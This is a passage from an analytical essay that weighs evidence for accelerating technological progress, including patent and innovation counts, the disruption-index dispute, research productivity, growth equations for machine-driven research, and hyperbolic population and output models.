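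John Smart, the president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but thought that they missed progress made by machines. Designing and manufacturing a modern car takes huge amounts of computation, and no historian lists those computations as inventions. Huebner told Adler that it makes no difference whether people or machines innovate, and that an innovation too small for historians to notice "is probably a minor event". A list of events that historians noticed can't settle this disagreement. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas of nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. Such records show much progress that Huebner's list omits, but few of them show it accelerating.

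Huebner's curve falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three events per year per billion people, in 2024. With about 8.1 billion people alive, that means fewer than 25 important events worldwide that year (own arithmetic). He told Adler that he wasn't predicting a return of the Dark Ages, since the larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did. To test the forecast, historians would have to extend the original list by the same criteria, and they would need some years of hindsight to do it well.

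A newer and much larger list casts doubt on the decline itself. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia articles and record where and when each one first worked. Their list ends in 1999, to give Wikipedia's editors time to cover recent innovations. They found that innovations per person rose greatly over the very long run, but in the last century stagnated in many European countries while rising steadily in the United States.

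This counts against Huebner's explanation, because if inventors everywhere were running out of things to invent, the country that invents the most should have slowed down too. It does not directly refute a world peak in 1873, because population grew fastest in countries that contributed few innovations. Wikipedia also has its own bias towards recent technology, and its editors are under less pressure than book authors to leave out minor entries.

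### Patents per head

Huebner used American patents as a second test, partly to avoid the problem of fast-growing poor countries. He divided the number of US patents granted to US residents each year by the US population. The result peaked in 1916, and he judged that the series since 1790 resembles a bell curve more than an exponential. But his graph shows an upswing in the 1990s, which a bell curve does not predict.

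The upswing continued. In *Creative Accounting* (2005), the science journalist Ronald Bailey wrote that patents per head had fallen by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart, using more recent data, put them at 95% of the peak. The Patent Office issued patent 8,000,000 in August 2011 and patent 12,000,000 in June 2024, and slightly less than half of the patents in that period went to US residents. That is roughly 450 a year per million residents (own arithmetic), while the ten-year averages on Huebner's graph are all below 400. If patents per head measure inventiveness, it has not lastingly declined since 1916.

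Patent counts are a poor measure of invention over long periods because patent law and companies' use of patents have changed. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, and in 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent holders. Software also became easier to patent. Large companies learned to collect patents to use in negotiations, so one product may now involve thousands of them. Such changes can raise the count without any increase in invention, and they undermine Huebner's use of the earlier fall as much as anyone's use of the later rise.

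Counts of scientific papers have the same problem. In *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (2025), David Matthews reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled from 1996 to 2023. Each researcher is unlikely to be making twice as many discoveries, so counts of patents and papers need to be combined with some measure of quality.

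### The disruption index

The best-known measure of this kind is the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption. It uses citations to judge whether a piece of work replaced what came before or added to it. If later patents cite an invention without citing the older patents it drew on, the index treats it as disruptive, on the assumption that it made the older work irrelevant. If they cite both, it counts as consolidating. The formula is

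CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later patents that cite only the invention, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. Most studies count citations over the first five years.

A hypothetical patent cites two older ones. Over the next five years, seven patents cite it, and two of those also cite one of its references. Three others cite its references but not the patent itself. The table shows the resulting score and how it changes if the references are missing from the database or the patent's reference list is much longer.

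| Imaginary patent | F | B | R | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two references | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Same patent, references missing from the database | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Same patent with twenty references | 2 | 5 | 13 | −0.15 |

In all three cases, seven later patents cite the invention. Missing references make a moderately disruptive patent look perfectly disruptive, while a longer reference list makes the same patent look consolidating. The dispute centres on these two effects.

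In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers going back to 1945 and 3.9 million patents going back to 1976. They reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive. The study attracted worldwide press coverage and influenced policy debates in the United States and Europe.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to missing references. About 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the study scored exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the histograms but not out of the averages. Of those patents, 78% had no recorded references. The critics opened 100 such patents at random and found that 98 did cite earlier work. As databases improved, such entries became rarer and the average score fell. When the critics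 removed everything that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each document's number of references and citations. Average disruption fell in the shuffled data almost exactly as it had in the real data. They concluded that the fall came from the structure of the database, since random citations can't become less innovative.

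Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that they had included works without references on purpose. Several founding patents of biotechnology cite no earlier patents because there was little to cite. They then ran the critics' statistical model, which separates the effect of having no references from the effect of time. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They also argued that shuffling the citations preserves the part of the index that counts R, so real and shuffled scores are bound to fall together. When they left R out of the index, disruption fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

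They also criticised SciSciNet, a free database that the critics had used for much of their work on papers. It contains about three times as many papers without references as the data in the 2023 study. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the subscription database that the study used, and Web of Science had the references for 45 of them. This greatly weakens the evidence from that sample. It does not refute the critics' finding that the decline nearly disappears in Web of Science too when papers with a score of 1 are removed, although that test also removes papers that correctly scored 1.

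*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. The critics' title was now more cautious, claiming only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, nevertheless told his university, VUB in Brussels, that almost the whole decline disappears after correction. He added that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, countered that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and even children's books rather than research. It also said that more than 100 independent studies had documented the decline, some without using citations. According to *The Economist*, the two teams still disagree about whether the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data properly.

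On patents, which matter more here than papers, the teams disagree less than their statements suggest. Both used the same public patent database and found a decline that remains after the correction, but they differ over its size and meaning. Park and colleagues point out that the drop for papers is about as large as the difference between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. That difference is small on a scale from −1 to 1, so the comparison mainly shows how poorly the index separates Nobel-winning work from ordinary work.

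A second criticism concerns longer reference lists. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that as researchers publish and cite more, the average score should fall whether or not the work has become less original, as in the last row of the table. After adjusting for this, they found that disruption may have increased between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues did control for changing citation habits, so the disagreement is over whether those controls are adequate. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee doubted before publication that scores from different decades are comparable.

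Macher and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the original study was missing many patent citations at the beginning and end of its period. They concluded that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. That number can rise even if the average patent becomes less disruptive. For example, if the number of patents triples while the disruptive share halves, inventors still produce 50% more disruptive patents. Park, Leahey and Funk have themselves said that breakthroughs continue but make up a shrinking share of a growing literature.

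The number of breakthroughs matters more for the law of accelerating returns than their share, but it is still an imperfect guide, because technology can improve quickly without disruption in this sense. Each generation of computer chips builds on the one before, so patents for better chips may well count as consolidating even while performance doubles every two years.

### New words in patents

When citations are missing, a patent's text can be used to estimate its importance. In 2021 Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy introduced a measure that compares the text of each patent with the text of earlier and later ones. According to Pictet, a Swiss investment group that builds on their method, an important patent is both new and influential, meaning that it differs from the patents before it but resembles those that follow.

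This measure resembles the CD index in purpose but doesn't depend on citations, so a lost reference list can't make an ordinary patent look like a breakthrough. It needs later patents for comparison, so the newest inventions are always the hardest to judge. Park and colleagues checked the CD index against a list of landmark patents from Kelly's team. The 37 landmark patents since 1980 averaged 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents, so the CD index contains some information about importance despite its faults.

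Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a simpler text measure that covers only originality. He counts a patent as creative if a high share of its terms appear in no earlier patent. For example, patents about "cloud computing" were creative in 2007, when the phrase first appeared, and derivative afterwards. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* (2024), he reports that Americans obtained 50% more patents per head in the 2000s than in the 1950s, but only about half as many creative ones. The creative share therefore fell to about a third of its earlier level (own arithmetic).

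Creative patents per head have a correlation of 0.76 with productivity growth, while total patents moved in the opposite direction between the 1950s and the 2000s. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there is only one data point per decade since the 1930s. The pattern also appears within the computer equipment industry, where creative patenting rose by 70% during the 1980s and 1990s and then fell by 30%. Productivity growth in that industry dropped from 4.4% a year in 1995–2006 to 1.9% afterwards, around when computing power per dollar began to grow more slowly. The industry's total number of patents rose exponentially throughout.

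Kalyani's results are the best evidence here that simple patent counts exaggerate recent progress. But new vocabulary is an imperfect measure of new technology, because an invention can be important without needing a new name, and patent lawyers may reuse standard phrases more than they once did. Kalyani also warns that patents and productivity figures may miss innovation in services, such as the convenience of shopping online.

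### Inventions as combinations of inventions

These counts don't show why invention should speed up or slow down. The economist Brian Arthur proposed one possible explanation for acceleration, which is that most inventions combine existing ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of inventions. If a fixed proportion of the pairs led to something new, growth would be hyperbolic.

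Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out when this argument holds. Their model has two main ingredients. One is the number k of existing inventions that go into each new one. The other is ageing, which makes old inventions less likely to contribute. In the first version, the usefulness of an invention falls as a power γ of the number of inventions made after it. If γ is 0, inventions never age, and larger values mean faster ageing. For γ below 1, the total number of inventions N grows at the speed

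dN/dt = c·N^((1−γ)k)

where c is a constant. This is the general growth equation with B = (1−γ)k − 1. It has a finite-time singularity whenever (1−γ)k is greater than 1. With pairs of inventions (k = 2) and no ageing, the exponent is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential. At γ = 0.75 it is 0.5, and the number of inventions grows only as the square of time (own arithmetic).

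In a second version, an invention's usefulness falls exponentially with age, so very old inventions drop out almost completely. Growth still looks hyperbolic at first, but eventually only a fixed number of recent inventions can combine, and the total rises in a straight line. No singularity occurs, however many inventions go into each new one. Nobody could predict this from early data, just as nobody can work out a logistic curve's ceiling from its early points.

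That result depends on the model measuring an invention's age by the number of later inventions rather than in years. If inventions instead became obsolete after twenty years, faster invention would put more of them within that window, and the total could still become infinite if invention started out fast enough (own calculation). Which kind of ageing is more realistic is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields.

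Solé and colleagues compared the model with the cumulative number of US patents from 1835 to 2010. No single curve fits the whole series. During the Industrial Revolution, the exponent was about 1, which means exponential growth. It then fell to about 0.5 for much of the twentieth century and rose to about 2 after 1980. The best-fitting hyperbola for this last period becomes infinite in 2027. The researchers warned that choosing which part of the series to fit is "far from simple", and that Patent Office policy had affected the figures.

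The model can reproduce all three periods only if ageing changes oddly. With pairs of inventions, γ would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and then drop to zero after 1980 (own arithmetic), as if old patents had suddenly become as useful to inventors as recent ones. Looser patent rules are a more natural explanation for the surge. Solé and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the same records, which found that new technological capabilities were appearing more slowly while inventors kept combining existing ones.

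The hyperbola has since failed an out-of-sample test. It implies that the total number of US patents would grow more than fourfold between August 2011 and June 2024, but patent numbers rose from 8 million to 12 million, a 50% increase (own arithmetic).

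## Research effort and what it yields

The number of inventions depends partly on how many people are trying to invent things. A technology that improves by 5% every year looks effortless on a graph, but companies may be paying for more and more researchers to achieve each year's 5%. Economists separate the two with a definition:

percentage growth = research effort × research productivity

If research effort doubles while growth stays at 5%, research productivity has halved. Kurzweil's corrected model of computing rules out such a fall. The economist Paul Romer also assumed constant research productivity, for whole economies, in a 1990 model that later won him a Nobel Prize.

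### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption on single products, firms and the whole US economy. They measured effort as research and development (R&D) spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives an "effective number of researchers", which does not rise merely because salaries do.

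The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have reached about 630% a year by 2014 (own arithmetic). Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in crop research, where they compared research effort with the percentage growth of yields. In medicine, they counted the years of life saved by falling deaths from cancer and heart disease, and found that research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease.

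"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity for the whole US economy as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) per unit of research effort. TFP rises when output grows faster than the labour and capital that go into it. By this measure, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that pace of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep TFP growing at the same rate.

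*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeated the firm-level analysis for Germany and China. It divided each firm's average growth over a decade by its effective number of researchers, then compared successive decades. It used four measures of growth, including sales and employment. In Germany, research productivity fell by 2.4% to 7.8% a year, depending on the measure. The Chinese firms increased their research effort by more than 20% a year, and their research productivity fell by 15.4% to 29.3% a year.

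The Chinese figures are probably weak evidence of how hard new ideas are to find. Many of the firms had just started doing research, and early on they could copy foreign technology cheaply. When the two economists compared the first and second halves of the 2010s, the decline was only 7.3% a year. Their German sample also shrank from 64,902 firms to between 230 and 1,317, because the method requires firms with records over two decades.

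| Where | Measure of output | Years for research productivity to halve | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 10 (own arithmetic) | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | TFP | 13 | Bloom and colleagues |
| German firms, 1992–2017 | Average of four measures | 13 | Boeing and Hünermund |
| Chinese firms, 2001–2019 | Average of four measures | 3 | Boeing and Hünermund |
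| Chinese firms, 2010–2019 | Five-year comparison | 9 (own arithmetic) | Boeing and Hünermund |

Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that output per worker or hour in American manufacturing rose by about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007 but hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Growth in the sector's total factor productivity (TFP) also fell to near zero.

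### Disputes over the yardstick

Ideas have no natural unit, so the size of the decline in research productivity depends on the unit an economist picks. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) found that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Guzey and colleagues also pointed out that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent in measuring progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years for medicine. Bloom and colleagues used years because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line, but crop yields and, since 1950, American TFP have risen in roughly straight lines too.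 Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, likewise asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that the choice of unit is a convention. They said they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and that their case is stronger if rising effort now produces only linear growth. This is a good answer for the law of accelerating returns, because Kurzweil's claims are about percentage growth. Percentages are therefore the right unit for testing them, however an idea is defined.

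TFP is harder to defend as a measure of technology. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real output per person had doubled. Recessions and badly run markets can lower TFP without any loss of technical knowledge, and free services such as Wikipedia hardly affect it. Guzey and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it to measure innovation. That goes too far for the American comparison, because recessions mostly average out over about seventy years, but the figure of 41 is much less precise than it looks.

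The case studies can't replace TFP as a test of Kurzweil's law. The law allows for diminishing returns within each technology, so falling productivity in chip or cancer research is compatible with it. Bloom and colleagues see the same difficulty and use TFP because it should capture the contribution of entirely new products.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors, so counting all of its R&D as chip research exaggerates the increase in effort. When Bloom and colleagues left out unrelated research, they estimated an 8-fold rise instead of an 18-fold one. Guzey and colleagues then showed that a few more assumptions, such as talented engineers leaving for software firms, could turn the estimated decline in research productivity into an improvement. They presented this as an exercise and thought it very unlikely that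 the research effort behind each doubling had stayed the same. Nintil noted that Intel's own R&D has a large effect on the result, and wondered whether the company had simply become worse at research.

Firm-level figures have a different weakness. A company can grow by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to technology as a whole. The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*, a later essay on the German and Chinese data, acknowledges this and adds that firms benefit from research done elsewhere. If less of that knowledge reached them over time, their own research would seem to become less productive.

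Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reject the usual explanation. Using US census records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that an extra dollar of R&D raised a firm's productivity more in later years than in earlier ones. They attribute the whole sector's stagnation to rivalry between firms, whose inventions make one another obsolete faster. Both results could be true, since research may pay each firm well while much of its gain comes at other firms' expense.

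The data show that research productivity has not been constant. For it to have been constant in chips, the whole 18-fold increase in research effort would have to be a measurement error. Romer himself said in 2018 that something must offset the great increase in the number of researchers. The data are also evidence against any automatic tendency to accelerate, because several decades of more researchers with better tools did not raise the growth rate. The data don't show why productivity fell. Ideas may be harder to find, companies may have become worse at finding them, or rivals may be wasting more of one another's work. The data also don't cover research done by machines that become more numerous and more capable as technology improves.

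### When machines do the research

Growth economists describe this case with an equation for the production of knowledge:

dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and δ scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the results. The exponent φ combines two opposite effects. Better technology gives researchers better tools, which raises φ, but the easiest discoveries come first, which lowers it.

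Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·S^λ·A^(φ−1). If effort is fixed and φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. To keep it constant, S^λ has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of S, where r = λ/(1−φ)

Now suppose that machines do all the research and that their total effort rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with s·A, where s is a constant, turns the equation into

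dA/dt = δ·s^λ·A^(λ+φ)

This is the general growth equation with B = λ + φ − 1. Growth is hyperbolic, reaching a singularity in finite time, if λ + φ > 1. When φ < 1, this condition is equivalent to r > 1.

Each time A doubles, research gets harder, and effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep A's percentage growth rate constant. The doubling of A also doubles the machines' effort. Growth therefore speeds up if the required factor is less than 2 (r > 1) and slows down if it is more than 2 (r < 1).

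Chips are well above the threshold. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year and effort by about 6.7%, so r is roughly 5, and each doubling needed only about 15% more effort than the last. If λ is 1, φ is 0.8. If chips did all the chip research, and effort were proportional to transistor count, the next doubling would take 1.5 years and the following two 0.9 and 0.5 years. The equation gives an infinite transistor count after about three and a half years (own arithmetic).

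For the whole US economy, r is well below that threshold. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, puts the r implied by Bloom and colleagues' TFP figures at about 0.32. Keeping growth steady would then take almost nine times as much research effort for each doubling of TFP. If λ is 1, φ is about −2.1. If growth starts at 1% a year and machine effort rises in proportion to TFP, the first doubling takes about 160 years and the second about 690. The feedback shortens the first doubling, which would take about 250 years with fixed effort, but growth still slows (own arithmetic).

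Growth could still speed up greatly with an r below 1. The last calculation ties the machines' effort to TFP, but computers have improved far faster than that. If machines did all research and their effort doubled every 1.7 years, the recent pace for AI chips per dollar, an r of 0.32 would allow TFP to grow by about 13% a year (own arithmetic). That would transform an economy used to 1%, though growth would be exponential and would last only as long as the chips kept improving. Even with an r above 1, an explosion could take a long time. If λ + φ were 1.05 and growth began at 2% a year, growth in the equation would become infinite only after a thousand years (own arithmetic).

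Both values of r depend on an assumption that the data do not test. *Estimating Idea Production* points out that Bloom and colleagues take λ to be 1, or at least well above zero, when they conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Research effort rose over the period while TFP growth did not. That could mean that more research offset growing difficulty, or it could mean that measured research effort has little influence on TFP. If the second explanation is right, there is little reason to trust the figure of 0.32. Neither value is an estimate for research on AI itself, which is what Good's hypothesis requires.

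The equation also treats effort as a single quantity, although research needs more than thinking. A chip designer has to manufacture and test new chips, and an AI researcher needs scarce hardware to train experimental models. Suppose that effort combines thinking, M, with experiments, X, as S = M^a·X^(1−a). If M rises in proportion to A while X stays fixed, growth accelerates only if a·r is greater than 1. With an r of 5, a has to exceed 0.2. With an r of 0.32, no value of a between 0 and 1 is large enough. This formula favors acceleration, because enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If every result needed a fixed number of experiments, effort would be limited by the number of experiments that laboratories could run.

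Remaining human work would have a similar effect. If machines did nine tenths of the tasks in a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth of its usual time.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a less mathematical case for diminishing returns in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *Technology Review*. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect they called the complexity brake. Their main example was the brain. They wrote that faster computers would not produce human-level intelligence without the right software, and that writing that software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. That understanding, they said, was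 developing slowly.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because the genome contains it. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which describe the brain, and concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also denied that software was standing still. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms had sped up solving one standard planning problem by a factor of about 43,000, and better hardware by a factor of about 1,000.

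The genome argument limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not the work needed to understand the resulting brain. Even a short computer program can be very hard to decipher. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve enormously, but not whether researchers' productivity was falling, because it gives their output without the number of researchers.

Later events weakened the premise that Allen and Greaves relied on. Engineers have trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data to write, program and solve mathematical problems, without first working out how people think. But the brake does not depend on the example of the brain. In the equation it is the claim that φ is low, which the productivity data support. A low φ is not enough to rule out an explosion, because research productivity in chips fell 18-fold and r there is still far above 1.

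### Exponential effort and linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet went further than Allen and Greaves. In his 2012 blog post *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science as a whole advances linearly even though the resources behind it grow exponentially. He estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold over fifty years of the twentieth century, but he thought physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought the stock of useful algorithms was only a few times better.

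Chollet explained this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random amount of effort required. Researchers enter one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and make the most important set of remaining discoveries that their effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet described the fall as exponential and concluded that exponentially growing effort only just offsets it.

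The three figures don't fall by a constant factor, though. The second contribution is 61% below the first, and the third is only 21% below the second (own arithmetic). More importantly, a finite pool of discoveries must eventually run out, so the model assumes much of what it is supposed to show. Chollet saw that new fields open new pools, but he modelled these openings as another finite pool. He had no data and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied evidence for his hypothesis.

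Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the unit. Suppose that research becomes harder by a constant factor with every unit of progress:

dA/dt = k·S·e^(−cA)

Here k sets the pace and c sets how fast the difficulty rises. If S grows exponentially at rate g, then A soon rises nearly linearly, as Chollet claims, by g/c a year. But the same progress, measured by Y = e^(cA), grows exponentially at rate g (own derivation). Both descriptions fit computer chips, where the number of transistors has grown exponentially, so the number of doublings has grown linearly. Chollet judged physics and algorithms by his impression of their importance, which has no agreed scale, so his examples can't show that progress is linear rather than exponential.

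Chollet applied the same reasoning to a machine that improves itself. Each discovery makes the machine faster at finding the next one, but each is also less important than the last by a constant factor. The total importance of its discoveries therefore has an upper limit, and so does its speed. Progress slows towards zero unless someone supplies exponentially growing computing power. Chollet allowed that progress could be exponential at first if many big discoveries remain. His model cannot be used to estimate how many remain, and a burst of very rapid improvement that later fades would still be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

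## World population and economic output

Records of population and economic output go back much further than records of research budgets, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of important events. The early figures are rough, but they show growth speeding up over most of the last ten thousand years. Population growth then went from speeding up to slowing down within a few decades.

### A doomsday date in November 2026

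In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation in *Science* that makes world population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually expect a growing population to slow down as its members compete for food, which produces a logistic curve. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population might protect and feed its members better, and so grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

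N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. The curve corresponds to a B of about 1.01 in the general growth equation (own arithmetic), so the percentage growth rate rises almost in proportion to population.

The researchers gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population data of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. They did not expect the population to become infinite. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster used the equation to make a point about population growth, and the article in *Science* called for families of little more than two children.

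| Start of year | Equation, billions (own arithmetic) | UN estimate, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast was fairly accurate for a third of a century. Umpleby, a systems scientist, lists later checks of it, including one that *Science* printed in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Since then, it has fallen further and further behind. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the equation gives about 1.7 trillion people (own arithmetic), roughly 200 times the real number.

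The growth rate fell below the equation's prediction long before total population did. According to the equation, population should have grown by 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.9% in 1993 (own arithmetic). The actual rate was higher at first, because death rates had fallen quickly after the war, but it peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). It dropped below the equation's rate around 1975, but earlier growth had been fast enough to keep total population above the equation's figure for nearly twenty more years. Korotayev's date for the break, the early 1970s, fits the growth rate better than the total.

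Falling birth rates caused the break. Women had on average almost five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one, whereas the researchers had assumed that a richer and better organised society would keep using its advantages to support more people.

A plain exponential would have been a much better forecast. If population had grown at a constant 2% a year from 1960, it would have reached about 11 billion by 2025 (own arithmetic), which is a third too high, while the hyperbola's forecast was nearly twelve times too high. In 1960, however, the hyperbola fitted the previous two thousand years far better. Its out-of-sample forecasts held for 33 years and then failed completely, so a few decades of accurate forecasts are not enough to confirm a curve of this kind.

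### More people and more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in 1993. It starts with the assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, that before modern times any gain in income led to more surviving children until income per person was back at subsistence. Suppose that output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land:

output per person = A·P^(−a)

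The exponent a reflects how much crowding on the land reduces what each person can produce. If output per person always returns to subsistence, population has to grow 1/a times as fast as technology. Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of an idea that improves technology by a given percentage, and that everyone can copy it. The growth rate of technology is then c·P, where c is a constant, and

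dP/dt = (c/a)·P²

This is the general growth equation with B = 1. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, which let population grow twice as fast. Ideas can have this effect because using an idea does not use it up. A farmer can copy a better plough without taking anything from its inventor, whereas a second farmer on the same field leaves less land for the first.

Kremer tested the mechanism on a population series going back a million years. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer estimated B at between about 1.0 and 1.2 from data that stop around the time birth rates began to fall. Roodman used a different statistical method and data up to 2019, and got about half that for population.

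Besides fitting a curve, Kremer compared regions that were cut off from one another when seas rose at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. If more people mean more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. This matches the order around 1500, when Eurasia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The comparison can't prove the mechanism, because there are only a few regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals, but it doesn't depend on guesses about the Stone Age population.

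Kremer's mechanism explains why population growth could accelerate and why that acceleration stopped. Once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children, new ideas raise incomes instead of population. The number of people who can have ideas then grows more slowly, so the force behind the acceleration does too.

### Roodman's model of world output

Richer people can still finance more research, even if they have fewer children. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, therefore studied the total output of the world economy. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people each produced about $400 a year in 1990 prices, to 2019, when the total was $73.6 trillion. He fitted an equation of this form:

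growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the pace of growth, and δ allows for decay, as when buildings wear out. His model differs from earlier ones in its random shocks, which occur continuously and have lasting effects, so a plague or an early invention can shift everything that follows by centuries. He used the fitted equation to simulate thousands of alternative histories, which gave him a range of likely outcomes for every date as well as a single curve.

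His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times as large would tend to grow about three and a half times as fast (own arithmetic). In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but this figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

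The estimate of B is fairly stable. Raising or lowering the older data by their margins of error keeps B between 0.49 and 0.62 and shifts the median date by no more than four years. The choice of which data to include matters somewhat more. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 lowers B to 0.43. Including three estimates from before 10,000 BCE raises it to 0.63 and brings the date forward to 2041.

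These checks are less reassuring than they seem, because nobody has measured the output of ancient economies. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, and the early output figures are essentially population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income, so these figures add little to the evidence Kremer already had.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing that year's actual output with the simulated range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of that range, and all the values since 1990 have been low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random instead of coming in runs. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies. Under the model, the slowdown since the 1960s could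 only be a long run of bad luck.

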